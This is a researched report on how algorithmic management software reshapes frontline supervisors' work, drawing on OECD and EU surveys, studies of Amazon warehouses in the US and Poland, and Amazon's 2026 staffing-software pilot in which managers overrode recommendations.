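# How management algorithms change the work of human supervisors

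## What management software does and what is left to supervisors

Algorithmic management is the use of software to fully or partly automate tasks that human managers once did, such as scheduling, monitoring work and evaluating workers. It includes programs that assign shifts by fixed rules, without artificial intelligence, as well as machine-learning models that predict how many customers will visit a shop on Saturday. *Algorithmic Management* (Wood, 2024) traces the term to a 2015 study by Lee and colleagues of Uber and Lyft, ride-hailing companies whose apps assigned drivers trips and rated them on the results.

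Ordinary employers have since adopted similar software and use it alongside supervisors, whom the ride-hailing apps largely did without. Frontline supervisors manage workers directly. They include shift supervisors in shops, area managers in warehouses, team leaders in call centres and dispatchers in trucking firms. "Middle manager" is a broader term for anyone between the workers and top management, including frontline supervisors.

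### Instructing, monitoring, evaluating

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) sorts management software by function in *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* Instruction tools allocate shifts, tasks or clients, or tell people how to do a job. Monitoring tools record details such as working time, speed, location or the tone of a phone call. Evaluation tools set targets, keep leaderboards, and reward or penalise workers for their performance.

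*Algorithmic Management* (Wood, 2021), an earlier review for the European Commission, gives everyday examples of each. For instruction, some American shops schedule their staff with a system called Kronos, which combines information about the workforce with data on customer traffic and the weather. For monitoring, a large US retailer used a program that had preset times for basic tasks, such as putting out a given number of pallets, and alerted management when a worker missed the time. Evaluation can start from a human opinion. At the consultancy Deloitte, team leaders answer four questions about each employee at the end of a project, and the firm combines the answers, weighted by the length of the project, into an ongoing comparison of that person with the rest of the workforce.

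These functions overlap, since a pallet time recorded on Monday can count against a worker in Friday's review. Researchers also divide them differently. A 2020 review by Kellogg and colleagues, which much of the field follows, lists direction, evaluation and discipline, with discipline covering both punishment and reward. The OECD puts punishment and reward under evaluation, and found that across the six countries it studied, fewer firms had tools to sanction poor work (14%) than to reward good work (23%). Outside platform work, as Wood notes, software seldom dismisses anyone by itself, so someone still has to tell the worker.

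### The job before the software

The frontline supervisor's job has usually had four main parts. Supervisors assigned work and judged effort, mostly by watching. They granted exceptions, such as letting someone leave early or overlooking a slow morning after a bad night's sleep. They also passed information both ways, telling staff what head office wanted and, when they felt able to, telling head office that it could not be done.

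All of this depended on discretion, a manager's freedom to depart from a rule or a system's output. Discretion is different from decision rights, which determine who in an organisation may make, change or override a given decision. A shop supervisor may have the formal right to change next week's schedule but very little discretion to do so if the budget for hours is fixed and a regional manager queries every change.

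Supervisors' position was awkward long before software arrived. Lippert (2023), in *AI and the Transformation of Work*, quotes an older description of the middle manager as "both the controller and controlled". Supervisors face conflicting demands because they answer both to workers and to senior managers, and now to a system as well. This strain is usually called role conflict.

In Lippert's own case, software took over some of the supervisor's old job but not all of it. Booklore, a Canadian book chain with about 4,800 store employees, adopted Quinyx, a scheduling system that forecasts the workload, estimates how many people the shop floor will need and drafts the schedule. A senior director said that the system had cut the time spent on scheduling by 75%. But Cecilia, an associate general manager, still reviewed the drafts and redistributed hours among her staff to fit what she knew of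 their needs and skills. She also had to deal with the staff's reaction. Early on, the system produced shifts of about three hours, which were "very difficult to sell to the team".

At Booklore, the software took over the calculations, while the manager still handled the exceptions and the explaining. This evidence is thin, because it rests on three interviews at one company. Lippert found the company through the software vendor's customer success stories, which are unlikely to feature dissatisfied managers.

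### From advice to automatic decision

How much is left to a supervisor depends a good deal on what happens if the supervisor does nothing. If the software only advises, nothing happens until a manager acts. A dashboard shows performance figures for a manager to interpret, or a program proposes a schedule that takes effect once a manager approves it. Other software sends out the schedule or issues the warning unless a manager steps in, so the manager's inaction counts as consent. Software that decides alone acts without giving a manager the chance to step in first.

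The European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS) draws its lines slightly differently in *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). It separates assisted management (the dashboard), augmented management (the schedule awaiting approval) and automated management, where people have little or no part in the individual decision. Wood has a longer scale, adapted from the one engineers use for self-driving cars. At the bottom is assistance, where managers must keep using their own judgement to review, ignore or overrule the system. Partial automation runs without them unless they choose to intervene. Wood reserves the term "algorithmic management" for systems that direct, evaluate and discipline all at once, a narrower use than the ordinary one, and divides these into three levels:

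- conditional, where managers have to respond when the system calls for them, and may overrule it;
- high, where the system runs normally without managers, though they can still step in;
- full, where no manager could intervene even if they wanted to.

Ride-hailing comes closest to the high level. Platforms can deactivate drivers whose customer ratings fall too low, blocking their accounts temporarily or permanently. Ride-hailing also allows a very large span of control, the number of people who report directly to one manager. Lee and colleagues described a few managers in each city overseeing hundreds of drivers.

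Most systems elsewhere are less automated. EPRS concludes that many of those now in use assist decisions or handle predefined situations, and Wood argues that algorithmic management in most cases cannot work without human managers. One reason is that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing where they significantly affect a person. Regulators want meaningful human involvement, which is review by a person with the information, time, competence and authority to reach a different result. Nominal review is a human check that exists on paper but does not affect the outcome in practice.

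The other reasons are practical. Situations arise at work that nobody programmed for, and a person on the spot can resolve them. Even the food-delivery platforms Deliveroo and Foodora kept dispatchers in Germany to watch orders in real time and solve problems. Managers also have their own preferences. The makers of Percolata, a retail system that can schedule staff automatically, reported that store managers often used its forecasts of customer demand but wrote the schedule by hand. Wood made the technical part of this argument in 2021, and it has become more dated than the rest because software can now handle far more unexpected situations than it could then.

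A system may depend on a manager to deliver a warning but give the manager no say in whether the worker deserves it, so its dependence on managers does not show that they still make the decisions.

### Four things a manager can do with an output

When the software produces a schedule, a score or a list of names, the supervisor may interpret it by working out what it indicates and explaining it to the people it affects. Cecilia did this when she tried to persuade workers to accept the short shifts. When interpreting becomes a large part of someone's work, researchers call that person an algorithmic broker. Brokers translate a system's output for the users who must act on it, or carry those users' knowledge back to its designers.

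A supervisor may also override the software's recommendation by making a different decision, or defer to it by following it without judging the case independently. Wood finds deference in studies of warehouses, including Amazon warehouses, where supervisors trusted the metrics more than their own discretion.

Finally, a manager can use the output as cover, attributing a decision to the system even though the manager wanted it anyway or could have changed it. Because cover is about what the manager tells other people, it can be combined with any of the other responses. For example, a manager might study a ranking carefully, agree with it, and still tell the person at the bottom that the computer decided.

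When a manager sends out a schedule unchanged, an outsider cannot easily tell whether the manager deferred to the software or checked every line and found nothing wrong. A log of accepted recommendations looks the same in both cases. An override is not necessarily a sign of good judgement either. Psychologists use the term algorithm aversion for people's tendency to abandon an algorithm's advice, often after seeing it make a mistake, even where it does better than they do. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output without enough checking and to miss the evidence against it.

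### What managers told the OECD

*Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, OECD, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on how managers see these tools. It analyses an employer survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. In the US, 90% said their firm had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan.

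Over three-quarters of the American managers reported ten or more of the fifteen kinds of tool on the OECD's list, whereas most Japanese adopters had only one. Among European firms, 69% had instruction tools and 67% had monitoring tools, but only 35% had evaluation tools.

These adoption rates need to be read with caution because the OECD defines a tool very broadly. The definition includes software that only collects data about workers, and a firm counts as an adopter if it uses a single tool. The OECD attributes the high rates to this breadth. EPRS compares them with a 2024 workplace survey by the EU's occupational safety agency, which asked a narrower question. In Germany, the OECD's figure was 78% of firms, while the agency's figure was 16.5%.

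Surveys of workers are probably a better guide than surveys of firms to how often supervisors mediate between software and staff, since a firm can own a tool that affects only a few of its staff. In Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), which uses data from 2024, 19% of EU employees report that a computer program monitors their performance, 18% that one allocates their tasks and 10% that one determines their hours. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, in *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), puts automatic scheduling much higher, at 24% of workers, and task allocation at 21%.

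The managers' opinions are the more interesting part of the OECD survey. Among the findings:

| Managers' answer | Share |
|---|---|
| The tools improve the quality of their decisions | 60% |
| It is unclear who is accountable for a wrong decision | 28% |
| They cannot follow the logic of the system's decisions or recommendations | 27% |
| The tools do not adequately protect workers' health | 27% |
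| Their job needs more analytical skill | 60% |
| Their job needs more social skill | 32% |

Nearly two-thirds of the managers who use the tools had at least one concern about them. It is a little odd that so many report better decisions when more than a quarter cannot follow the system's reasoning, though these may be different people. The concern about accountability is easier to understand. *Supervisors or System Stewards?* (2026), a statement from the managers' federation CEC European Managers, says that managers remain answerable for outcomes even when software does the daily controlling. The demand for social skills, which the OECD says include listening, empathy and resolving conflicts, fits a job in which supervisors spend more of the day explaining the software's outputs to the people affected.

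### More autonomy, or less?

Managers in the survey attributed the improvement in their decisions to more information, greater speed and more autonomy. But studies based on interviews and observation tend to find that managers have less autonomy. Wood's 2021 review concludes that the software limits the decisions low-level managers can make, leaving them to encourage workers and discipline those it has flagged. Briken and Taylor, who studied Amazon in Britain, wrote that "management consists of executing decisions based on data analytics".

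The findings may differ partly because they describe different managers. The OECD surveyed mid-level managers across whole economies, some of whom may have chosen or configured the tools they described, while the studies of lost discretion mostly concern the lowest rank of supervisor, in warehouses. The tools also differ. A draft schedule saves managers time and they can still rewrite it, but they may have less discretion when a productivity score is tied to a disciplinary procedure.

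The survey also relies on managers' own perceptions. Nobody checked whether their decisions had improved or counted how many they still made. Managers with better information and quicker answers could well feel freer while making fewer decisions than before. But the interview research is also skewed. Wood complains that, outside platform work, it rarely covers anything but warehouses, and that it generalises too readily from single cases. The two findings could both be true if the software widens the choices of managers who set it up and narrows those of the supervisors who receive its output, but a survey of mid-level managers cannot show that by itself.

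## Warehouse managers who enforce work rates they did not set

Supervisors in large warehouses do not choose the targets they work with or configure the software that supplies their figures. Much of the research on them concerns Amazon, where each area manager supervises a team of hourly workers. Area managers cannot change the work rate, but they have some say over what happens to workers who miss it. Researchers disagree about how much influence this gives managers and whether using it kindly does workers any lasting good.

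### From a scan to a warning

Tracking at an Amazon warehouse starts with barcodes on every item, shelf, container and worker's badge. Workers scan their badges when they log in, so the software can attribute each later scan to a person. In *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, Cheon and Erickson (2025) reconstructed the next steps in the tracking from workers' online forums and interviews with 16 workers at 16 warehouses in the United States.

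The software times the gap between scans and counts how many items a worker handles in an hour, which is the worker's rate. According to forum posts, the standard is over 200 items an hour for a newly hired picker, who fetches items from the shelves, and 420 in the busiest season. This leaves about 18 seconds per item in normal times and under nine at the peak. The rate appears on a screen at the workstation, and managers can follow it on a laptop.

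If the gap between a worker's scans grows too long, Amazon counts it as "time off task", its name for idle time. Workers reported thresholds of between two and five minutes. The scan data look the same whether a worker has stopped to talk to a friend or is standing beside a broken conveyor belt.

The New York Times' *The Amazon That Customers Don't See* (2021) describes the stage at which managers step in at JFK8, a warehouse on Staten Island with more than 5,000 workers. Automatic reports identified people who were struggling, and a single frontline manager could keep track of 50, 75 or even 100 workers. In internal documents, Amazon told managers to approach only the "top offender" for time off task in each department on each shift, so in practice the report ranked workers.

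The manager then asked the worker for an explanation. If there was a good reason, such as a broken machine, the manager typed in a code that excused the lost time. If the manager entered nothing, the time counted against the worker, even though the software had no information about what had caused the gap. Enough unexcused time could lead to a warning or dismissal.

Amazon's head of human resources for warehouses said the measure was meant to find out what was holding workers up. A spokeswoman said less than 1% of terminations in 2019 were over rate or time off task. Under JFK8's guidelines, managers did not have to write everyone up as long as workers knew that someone was auditing their time, which suggests the measure had a further purpose.

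### What a manager could excuse

The area manager's main power was to clear idle time. Workers told Cheon and Erickson that managers sometimes believed an explanation and took no further action, and sometimes gave a verbal warning, which they could escalate. Managers also recorded work that the scanners missed. Someone who carries empty containers or trains a recruit has nothing to scan and would look idle all day, so the manager or the worker has to enter a code for the work by hand.

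Some managers went further and edited the record. One worker described them opening an employee's activity details, clicking on the bar that showed the day's hours and changing it. The same worker said managers did this to protect their own throughput per hour, which is the total volume handled divided by hours worked. For example, if a team handled 9,000 items in 100 hours, its throughput would be 90 an hour, and hiding ten of those hours would raise it to 100.

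Managers who could excuse a worker's time off task did not always do so. Dayana Santos had worked at JFK8 for months, and her managers had praised her. One day her bus was late, so she lost her usual place and had to go to picking. Her station there was occupied, and her time off task mounted while she walked around the warehouse looking for another. Amazon fired her that afternoon. The excuse codes surely existed for explanations like hers. When Amazon contested her unemployment benefits, an administrative judge sided with Santos, noting that she had never received a warning and that Amazon had not proved she was off task.

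Amazon also relied on managers to tell workers when it eased enforcement of work rates. Early in the pandemic it stopped firing people for slow work, but it marked its instructions to managers "verbal guidance only" and expected them to tell each worker in person. Many workers at JFK8 did not know about the change until midsummer, when posted notices said it dated from March. Amazon ended the reprieve that autumn.

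The documents and company statements about these rules in The New York Times date from 2021 or earlier. That year, after the newspaper had asked repeatedly about the policy and about Santos, Amazon announced that it would no longer fire anyone for a single bad day. Cheon and Erickson published in 2025 but observed the forums from 2020 to mid-2022. One of their interviewees said that more than two hours of idle time meant "instant termination", which may describe the policy before the change. The two accounts are good evidence of how the sequence worked, but weaker evidence of what an area manager may cancel today.

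### Three practices in Amazon's Polish warehouses

The managers' own accounts come mainly from *The Algorithm's Middlemen*, a study of Amazon's warehouses in Poland. The researchers interviewed 26 middle managers, 14 in 2018–2019 and 12 in 2023–2025. Eleven were at level 4 of Amazon's hierarchy, which includes new area managers, safety staff and junior human-resources staff. Seven were experienced area managers at level 5, and eight were operations managers at level 6, who run shifts or departments.

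The researchers found interviewees through informal contacts and referrals from earlier interviewees. They admit that this can bring in too many frustrated people. To correct for this, they looked for accounts that did not fit and compared the interviews with documents and dashboards. They removed the dates from quotations to protect the speakers, so a reader cannot tell whether a complaint about the software comes from 2018 or 2025.

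Almost all the managers privately doubted the forecasts Amazon used for its plans. One said that three or four systems predicted deliveries and unloading without being properly connected, and that a crystal ball would work just as well. Another put the error at "40 or 50%". Some kept private spreadsheets that allowed for things the official systems missed, such as the weather. The Polish warehouses often serve German customers, who order more when it rains for weeks in summer, and managers who knew this called the staffing agencies and prepared overtime.

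The manager who gave the 40 or 50% figure said that when a forecast was bad, the team adjusted the plan with extra leave or overtime, told nobody higher up, and explained any discrepancy afterwards with "a good, cohesive narrative". The team was overriding the forecast and concealing it. The error figure is one manager's estimate, with no records behind it. It may be too high, because managers who laugh about failed forecasts may forget the accurate ones.

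The researchers call the second practice affective buffering, meaning that managers soften the effect of the figures on workers. Instead of quoting rates, one operations manager would ask a worker why he was 20% less productive than others on the same line, and whether something had broken down. The question still includes a number, arguably a more uncomfortable one, but it gives the worker a chance to explain. Another manager said that if a worker's computer had failed, managers could set the report aside and offer "a way out". Others quoted Amazon's Leadership Principles, the company's official code of conduct, to defend a worker against a poor evaluation.

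This kind of kindness could cause problems for managers. One sided with employees too often for the human resources department's liking, lost its support and then, by the manager's own account, fell into a trap someone had set. Another said the approach took too much extra work and explaining to keep up for long.

The researchers treat all this as quiet resistance, but that label seems too strong for some of it. Amazon told its American managers to ask what had happened and to enter legitimate excuses, so a Polish manager who accepts that a computer broke may simply be doing the job. The label better fits a manager who takes some personal risk to defend a worker with poor figures.

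The third practice is performative compliance, in which managers pretend to agree with things they privately dislike. Managers lead short meetings at the start of a shift and after lunch, where they praise small successes and press workers to meet targets. One manager wondered, "who am I doing this for?", while the workers waited for the meeting to end. An area manager disliked handing out "Bezosy", tokens named after Amazon's founder that workers can exchange for gadgets, but did it to seem "engaging" enough.

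Managers were also expected to keep quiet. One asked two or three questions at the end of a meeting and was reprimanded the next day for making the site look bad. Another disagreed with a superior but carried out the instruction slowly, in what the manager called "a kind of Italian strike". Managers were probably cautious partly because they feared for their own jobs. One was the only person left from a team of about ten.

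All the managers quoted about the forecasts were at level 6, as were most of those quoted about softening the figures. The experienced area managers at level 5 appear only in complaints about tokens and posters. The study therefore offers better evidence about the managers who plan a shift than about those who ask workers in person about the last twenty minutes.

### Whether quiet corrections prop up the system

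The study's main argument is that these managers strengthen the system they complain about. When a forecast is wrong or a productivity figure is unfair, a manager compensates locally with overtime or a forgiving conversation. Orders go out on time, dashboards stay green, and workers find the targets easier to bear. Central management then takes the results as evidence that the software is reliable and has no reason to change it. The researchers add that a humane manager can serve as a "moral alibi", helping people tolerate a form of control they might otherwise reject.

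Most of this is plausible, but the last step is an inference. The researchers interviewed nobody above level 6, so they have no direct evidence of how central management interprets the results. Forecasting errors are also hard to hide, because Amazon can compare the orders it predicted with the orders it received, and overtime in Poland changes neither number. The overtime does hide the damage a bad forecast would have done, such as late parcels.

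When a manager excuses an individual worker's slow hour, the company can learn from it only if the manager records the reason. If the manager enters a code for a broken machine, headquarters can count how often machines break and has what it needs to fix the problem. If the manager records nothing, the equipment fault stays hidden, and the system could well look better than it is. The study does not distinguish between these two kinds of leniency.

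The argument also doesn't show that managers should stop departing from bad forecasts. If they followed every one to the letter, workers would suffer first, through cancelled leave or overtime at short notice, and headquarters might not draw the right lesson. The researchers instead recommend that companies openly recognise this work and that unions represent middle managers too.

The study also describes how workarounds could change the rules. Managers would have to use them repeatedly and together, by sharing ways of getting round a metric, agreeing to treat certain indicators as unrealistic, or coordinating slow-downs across shifts. The company might then adjust its targets in practice or write the usual exceptions into its procedures. The interviews show the beginnings of this in one team, which had an informal rule of matching people to positions by their abilities. An older worker who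 could not read a scanner's small type, for example, might load containers instead. But the study reports no coordination across shifts and no target that changed as a result.

This leaves the claim rather hard to refute, because unchanged rules can be read as a sign that the workarounds stabilised the system, and changed rules as a sign that the workarounds were collective enough to change them. The researchers narrow the claim by tying it to Poland, where unions are weak and employees have few formal ways to contest a metric. A proper test would examine whether the rules change more often than in Poland in a country where managers and workers can object openly.

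The history of time off task in the US gives some support to the Polish study's view that open pressure achieves more than quiet kindness. Paul Stroup led corporate teams at Amazon that studied warehouse workers, and one of those teams found by experiment that prodding people about their productivity did too little good to justify the anxiety it caused. Work on the issue stalled when the pandemic began. Amazon softened the rule only in 2021, after workers in Alabama had made it a central complaint in an unsuccessful union campaign and a newspaper had repeatedly asked about it. The company said it had been reconsidering the policy for months. The Polish study's explanation still seems incomplete, because people at headquarters already had evidence against the practice and it continued anyway.

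### Managers who walk the floor and managers who leave it

American workers describe supervisors as having considerable power over the data. Cheon and Erickson call such a supervisor a "context prober", someone who checks whether a low figure is due to the worker or the circumstances. Managers walk along the lines to inspect the work and fill gaps in the record. They sometimes arrive unannounced and ask to scan a worker's badge to check that the worker is where the system says they are. Cheon and Erickson place this role at the conditional level of Wood's scale, where managers may overrule the software.

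Workers found the managers less predictable than the software. One worker, who had an hour of work wrongly recorded as a break, got it corrected thanks to "a decent relationship with management" and thought others might have had more trouble. Managers are unlikely to treat everyone equally if their leniency depends on how well they get on with each worker. Internal records from JFK8 for 2019 showed that Black workers were almost 50% more likely to lose their jobs than white workers, a figure Amazon said it could not confirm. The figure includes job losses for misconduct and absence as well as productivity, so it does not show how managers used their power to excuse people.

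The rate is also a poor guide to who is working hard. A worker with ten identical books can scan one ten times and then shelve the whole pile, which looks like very fast work. An area manager who trusts the ranking may question a worker who scans every book honestly and overlook one who uses this trick. Managers catch some tricks, but they also benefit from this one because it raises the figures.

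None of the 16 people interviewed was a manager, so the interviews show what managers did but little about why. The closest evidence comes from workers who had helped to run a shift. One said that in that job "you have to stop trying to think of everyone as a person", because all her attention went on the rate she needed by the end of the day. On the busiest days she would send someone picking for ten hours and forget to say hello. She kept reminding herself not to treat her fellow workers as numbers, but she easily forgot, which frustrated her.

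Craig Gent's research, which included food distribution centres, found nearly the opposite of the context prober. According to Cheon and Erickson's summary, managers withdrew from the shop floor once algorithmic management arrived. They understood the system's logic no better than the workers did, and they lost authority as decisions passed to the software. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a manager who follows a hundred people on a laptop may rarely deal with most of them but watch the one at the top of the list closely.

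Some companies deliver groceries within minutes from dark stores, which are small warehouses close to customers. *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026), a study of India's gig economy, describes handheld devices that guide dark-store workers to the right shelf and let the company time each task, much as at Amazon. *Lost in Automation* (2025) draws on 51 interviews at three dark stores in Spain to examine how such systems affect relations between managers and staff. It includes both middle managers and shop-floor workers, whereas each of the Amazon studies draws on interviews with only one of these groups.

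Vieira, in *Algorithmic Management*, reports from research in grocery delivery that some managers stepped back from direct control and became "algorithmic coaches", who mainly helped workers to meet the targets. They could do this because the workers had internalised the targets and pursued them willingly, despite exhaustion and even accidents. Such coaching is a form of deference, in the terms used here, because it takes the targets for granted, and Vieira thought these targets visibly unrealistic. It may still be friendlier than supervision that demands an explanation for every gap.

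### Answering to the figures and to the people

Role conflict is easy to see in these warehouses because managers answer for the same figures they apply to others. In Poland, the whole shift's rate is a key measure of the manager's own performance. Managers also complained that there were too many metrics, some of them contradictory, while senior staff expected every dashboard to "show green". A manager might think a worker deserves an easier day and know the forecast is wrong, but still need the shift's figures to look right by the evening.

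Managers can secretly work around the plans and rates they are given. A manager can keep a private spreadsheet alongside the official plan and do what the warehouse seems to need without telling anyone senior that the plan was bad. A manager can also edit a worker's hours to meet the dashboard's targets without asking the team to work faster. Such an edit can protect the worker from an unfair warning or the manager from an awkward question, and the record will not show why it was made.

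Some of the differences between the sites probably depend on whether workers or managers described them. Workers notice a manager who comes to scan their badge but would not know about a spreadsheet, and managers tend to remember their own acts of kindness. The type of work also matters. When people restock stations or train recruits, the scanners miss much of what they do, and someone has to be on hand to supply the missing information. A manager has less reason to be there if nearly every movement produces a scan.

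Technology seems to reduce human contact in very different places. Zanoni, Alberti and colleagues (2025), in *Humans in Digitalised Logistics*, studied warehouses in Belgium, Poland and the United Kingdom and found that coordinating work through devices substantially reduced human interaction. Workers and their representatives had little or no part in decisions about the technology.

But people within a company can also negotiate over how it uses such systems. *Between control and participation* (Krzywdzinski, 2024) follows the process from setting goals to producing and using the data, and describes intense bargaining among managers, engineers, data scientists, workers and their representatives. It concludes that, compared with platforms, conventional companies can automate management decisions only within narrow limits. So how much a supervisor may excuse depends partly on that bargaining.

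In the Polish interviews, a level 4 Amazon manager said that on the company's European calls, French and British colleagues would openly tell senior staff that something could not be done and how much time they needed, but Polish managers could not because it would look like weakness. This is one person's impression, but if it is right, the software alone cannot explain why Polish managers make their corrections in secret.

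## Amazon managers who overrode staffing software

Amazon's warehouse managers have usually had a say in where people work, though they do not set the work rate. If packing falls behind, a manager can send someone over from another area. In June and July 2026, Business Insider published two reports about software that Amazon was testing to direct these moves. The reports, which drew on internal planning documents and managers' Slack messages, showed that managers repeatedly changed or avoided the software's recommendations and that planners at the company were preparing to stop them.

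### How the software moves people

Amazon is testing the main program, Full Facility Load Balancing, in warehouses that use robots. According to AI Brief's *Amazon tests AI system for moving warehouse workers in real time* (2026), which summarises the June report, the program forecasts package volumes, recalculates staffing needs about every three minutes and recommends moving workers between roles. For example, if twelve people are packing and the program calculates that nine would be enough, it might recommend moving three to an area that is falling behind.

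Two other systems address the same problem. According to *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a summary of the July report published by IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, DOPLERS calculates how many people to place where, and Right Link Station automatically records when support staff check in. Those records presumably make it harder for a manager to keep a spare worker in a support role without being noticed.

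The planning documents estimated that load balancing could save about $193 million and nearly 7 million labour hours a year. That is about $28 an hour, so the estimate seems to be the hours saved multiplied by the cost of labour. Amazon said the figures were hypothetical and not guaranteed savings. It also called them inaccurate, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026). The estimate presumably depends on people moving when the software recommends it, which would explain why the planners were so interested in managers who refused.

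### Why managers got round it

Some managers ignored the software's staffing recommendations, and others asked engineers to switch off the automatic controls. Amazon's documents also recorded overstaffed areas, loopholes and manual changes to time records that hid hours. Soon after Amazon first tested enforcement, which limits managers' ability to override the recommendations, one warehouse manager asked on Slack for someone to turn it off immediately and promised to explain later. Within minutes, a product manager agreed to suspend it.

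Managers commonly complained that the software recommended cutting staff when package volume dipped briefly, even though they could see that the work had not gone away. The software recalculates every three minutes, so a recommendation can be out of date before a worker has crossed the building.

Managers also said the system pulled workers out of urgent areas and prevented managers from reassigning idle ones. While the systems synchronised, some workers could not receive new tasks. One manager blamed the automatic moves for packages that kept circling the warehouse instead of going through the first time, and wanted the system turned off until someone fixed it.

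Engineers could probably fix several of these faults, for instance by speeding up the synchronisation or making the program wait longer before it treats a dip in volume as a real change. Differences between individual workers are harder to deal with. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026) quotes a manager who asked whether the system understood that Henry, six foot three and 250 pounds, was "way better at chasing" than Henrietta, who was 67, under five feet tall and under 100 pounds.

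The message mentions Henry and Henrietta's age and size but not how either of them had done the job, though the manager may well have been right about them. Matching people to positions by ability, as one Amazon team in Poland did, can keep an older worker out of a job she does well. A manager's knowledge of the staff is useful and the software may lack it, but it can include unchecked prejudices.

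Some managers also wanted to keep more people in their own areas to protect productivity there. A manager responsible for packing benefits from three spare packers, while the area that goes without them suffers. The manager may sincerely believe that packing needs the extra people, so even an honest explanation for keeping them would not settle whether it does.

Paul Drecksler, who writes Shopifreaks, suspects that managers also resent software that may be meant to replace them, but none of the messages quoted in the summaries mentions this. More convincingly, he points out that Amazon wants managers to trust the software's decisions while still holding them accountable for the results. Managers who expect to be held responsible for late packages have good reason to keep a few extra people on hand.

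### Amazon's reply

Amazon said the premise of the July report was wrong. According to the company, it was testing the software at a small number of US sites, managers still made the final staffing decisions, and the software only gave them better information. A spokesman added that the Slack channel had only a few managers in it and existed to collect feedback on the pilot. The company also said that some of the quoted views came from an early planning document, and that the problems were neither widespread nor persistent.

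The objection about the Slack channel is fair, because people write to a feedback channel when something goes wrong and rarely when a move works well. The summaries also give no figure for how often managers overrode the software. The messages show that some managers objected strongly, but not how common this was across the pilot.

The messages are harder to reconcile with Amazon's statement that managers make the final decision. A manager with the final say would not need to ask a product manager to turn the system off. During the enforcement test, at least some of that authority had passed to the people who ran the software. Amazon's statement could still be accurate for the rest of the pilot if enforcement was a brief experiment and the system otherwise only made recommendations.

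Amazon has described a related tool, Project Eluna, in much the same way. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon's latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025), an article on the company's website, presents it as an AI system that recommends actions to operations managers, who otherwise have to watch dozens of dashboards. A manager can ask it where to shift people to avoid a bottleneck. Amazon planned to try it at a warehouse in Tennessee over the 2025 holiday season.

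In August 2026, BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* still described the stricter controls as planned. Amazon does not seem to have published any pilot results since then. Its plans for new technology can change quickly. By February 2026, Amazon had stopped using Blue Jay, a system of robotic arms that Greenawalt's article introduced alongside Eluna.

### The case for hard enforcement

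The planners concluded that good recommendations were necessary but not enough, because manual changes and old habits would weaken even the best model unless the system imposed limits. One document called enforcement "our highest-leverage mechanism", and another passage read "Hard enforcement is the end goal for 2026". The roadmap included closer tracking of overrides and limits on how far managers could depart from the recommendations. One measure of success for 2026 was fewer staffing interventions by managers.

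A better argument for enforcement than the one about old habits is that load balancing concerns the whole building, while each area manager is responsible for only part of it. If every manager keeps two spare people in case of trouble, the building may be short of staff in one place and overstaffed in several others, even though each manager has acted sensibly. Requiring every manager to follow the software could prevent this, if the software is right about where people should go.

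The planners also argued that without enforcement they could not properly measure the algorithm's accuracy. If the software recommends nine packers but the manager keeps twelve and every package leaves on time, nobody learns whether nine would have been enough. The manager may still conclude that packing needed twelve, and the same thing can happen on later shifts.

Managers choose when to override the software, so comparing the shifts on which they followed its advice with those on which they overrode it does not show whether overriding helped. For example, if managers followed the software on quiet shifts, when 1% of packages were late, and overrode it on hectic shifts, when 6% were late, overriding would look harmful. But if following the software on the hectic shifts would have made 10% of packages late, overriding reduced lateness. The records would not include that 10%, because managers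 never followed the software on those shifts.

The planners are therefore right that overrides make the software hard to evaluate, but they overstate the point. Amazon can still check its forecasts of customer orders. Forecasts of the work reaching a particular area are harder to check, because the number of items that reach packing depends partly on how many people are picking. Amazon cannot learn from ordinary records whether a move that a manager refused would have helped.

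Enforcing the software's recommendations would supply some of the missing evidence. If it assigns nine packers and they cannot keep up, engineers will see the backlog and can correct the error. But if Amazon enforced every recommendation in every warehouse, it could learn how well the software performs but not whether it performs better than managers, because it would no longer see what they would have achieved with the same shift.

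Counting interventions would not help either, because a system that blocks overrides lowers the count even if its recommendations are bad. Meanwhile, workers would walk back and forth between stations because of errors a manager might have caught, and managers would have to answer for the delays.

### An earlier test near Seattle

Bloomberg Businessweek reported in 2021 that Amazon had tried something similar in 2019. Starting around 2014, the company had brought employees to Seattle from warehouses where they planned staffing on spreadsheets, and its engineers turned their methods into a program called AutoFlow. Early versions sometimes recommended putting half a person at one station and half at another.

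In the spring of 2019, executives told the managers of BFI4, a large warehouse in Kent, Washington, to rely on the staffing software AutoFlow, which updated its recommendations every 15 minutes. Managers could step in if they saw something go wrong, but they mostly had to leave the software alone. Evan Shobe, who then ran the shipping department, said the message was to "let the train run into the wall" so that others could learn from the crash. He believed his team would have done better than the software, and found the instruction hard to accept.

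At first AutoFlow overreacted to modest changes in demand, sending workers to new stations and then back a couple of hours later. It improved over time, after managers stopped correcting it. This is probably the best evidence for the planners' position, because managers made much the same complaint about a later program in 2026.

Still, the account covers only one warehouse, and it includes no figures for the improvement and no similar site where managers carried on as before. The engineers might have fixed the overreaction just as quickly from a good list of the managers' objections. People also kept correcting the software. Amazon replaced the troubleshooter at each warehouse with an office in Tempe, Arizona, where employees could watch and compare several warehouses at once but could not walk over to a station to see why it had slowed down.

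### Making managers give a reason

Amazon's retail offices once restricted managers' overrides of software without banning them. The Los Angeles Times (2018) described an initiative called "hands off the wheel", which moved tasks such as forecasting demand and ordering stock to algorithms. At first, managers could easily raise an order, for instance when a brand was about to start an advertising campaign not reflected in the software's forecast. Later, managers had to justify overrides and became reluctant to make them.

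Engineers can count and check written reasons for overrides, as they can with the codes that excuse idle time. But having to write a reason discourages good corrections as well as bad ones. A warehouse manager has even less time to write one than a buyer in an office, because the next recommendation may arrive three minutes later.

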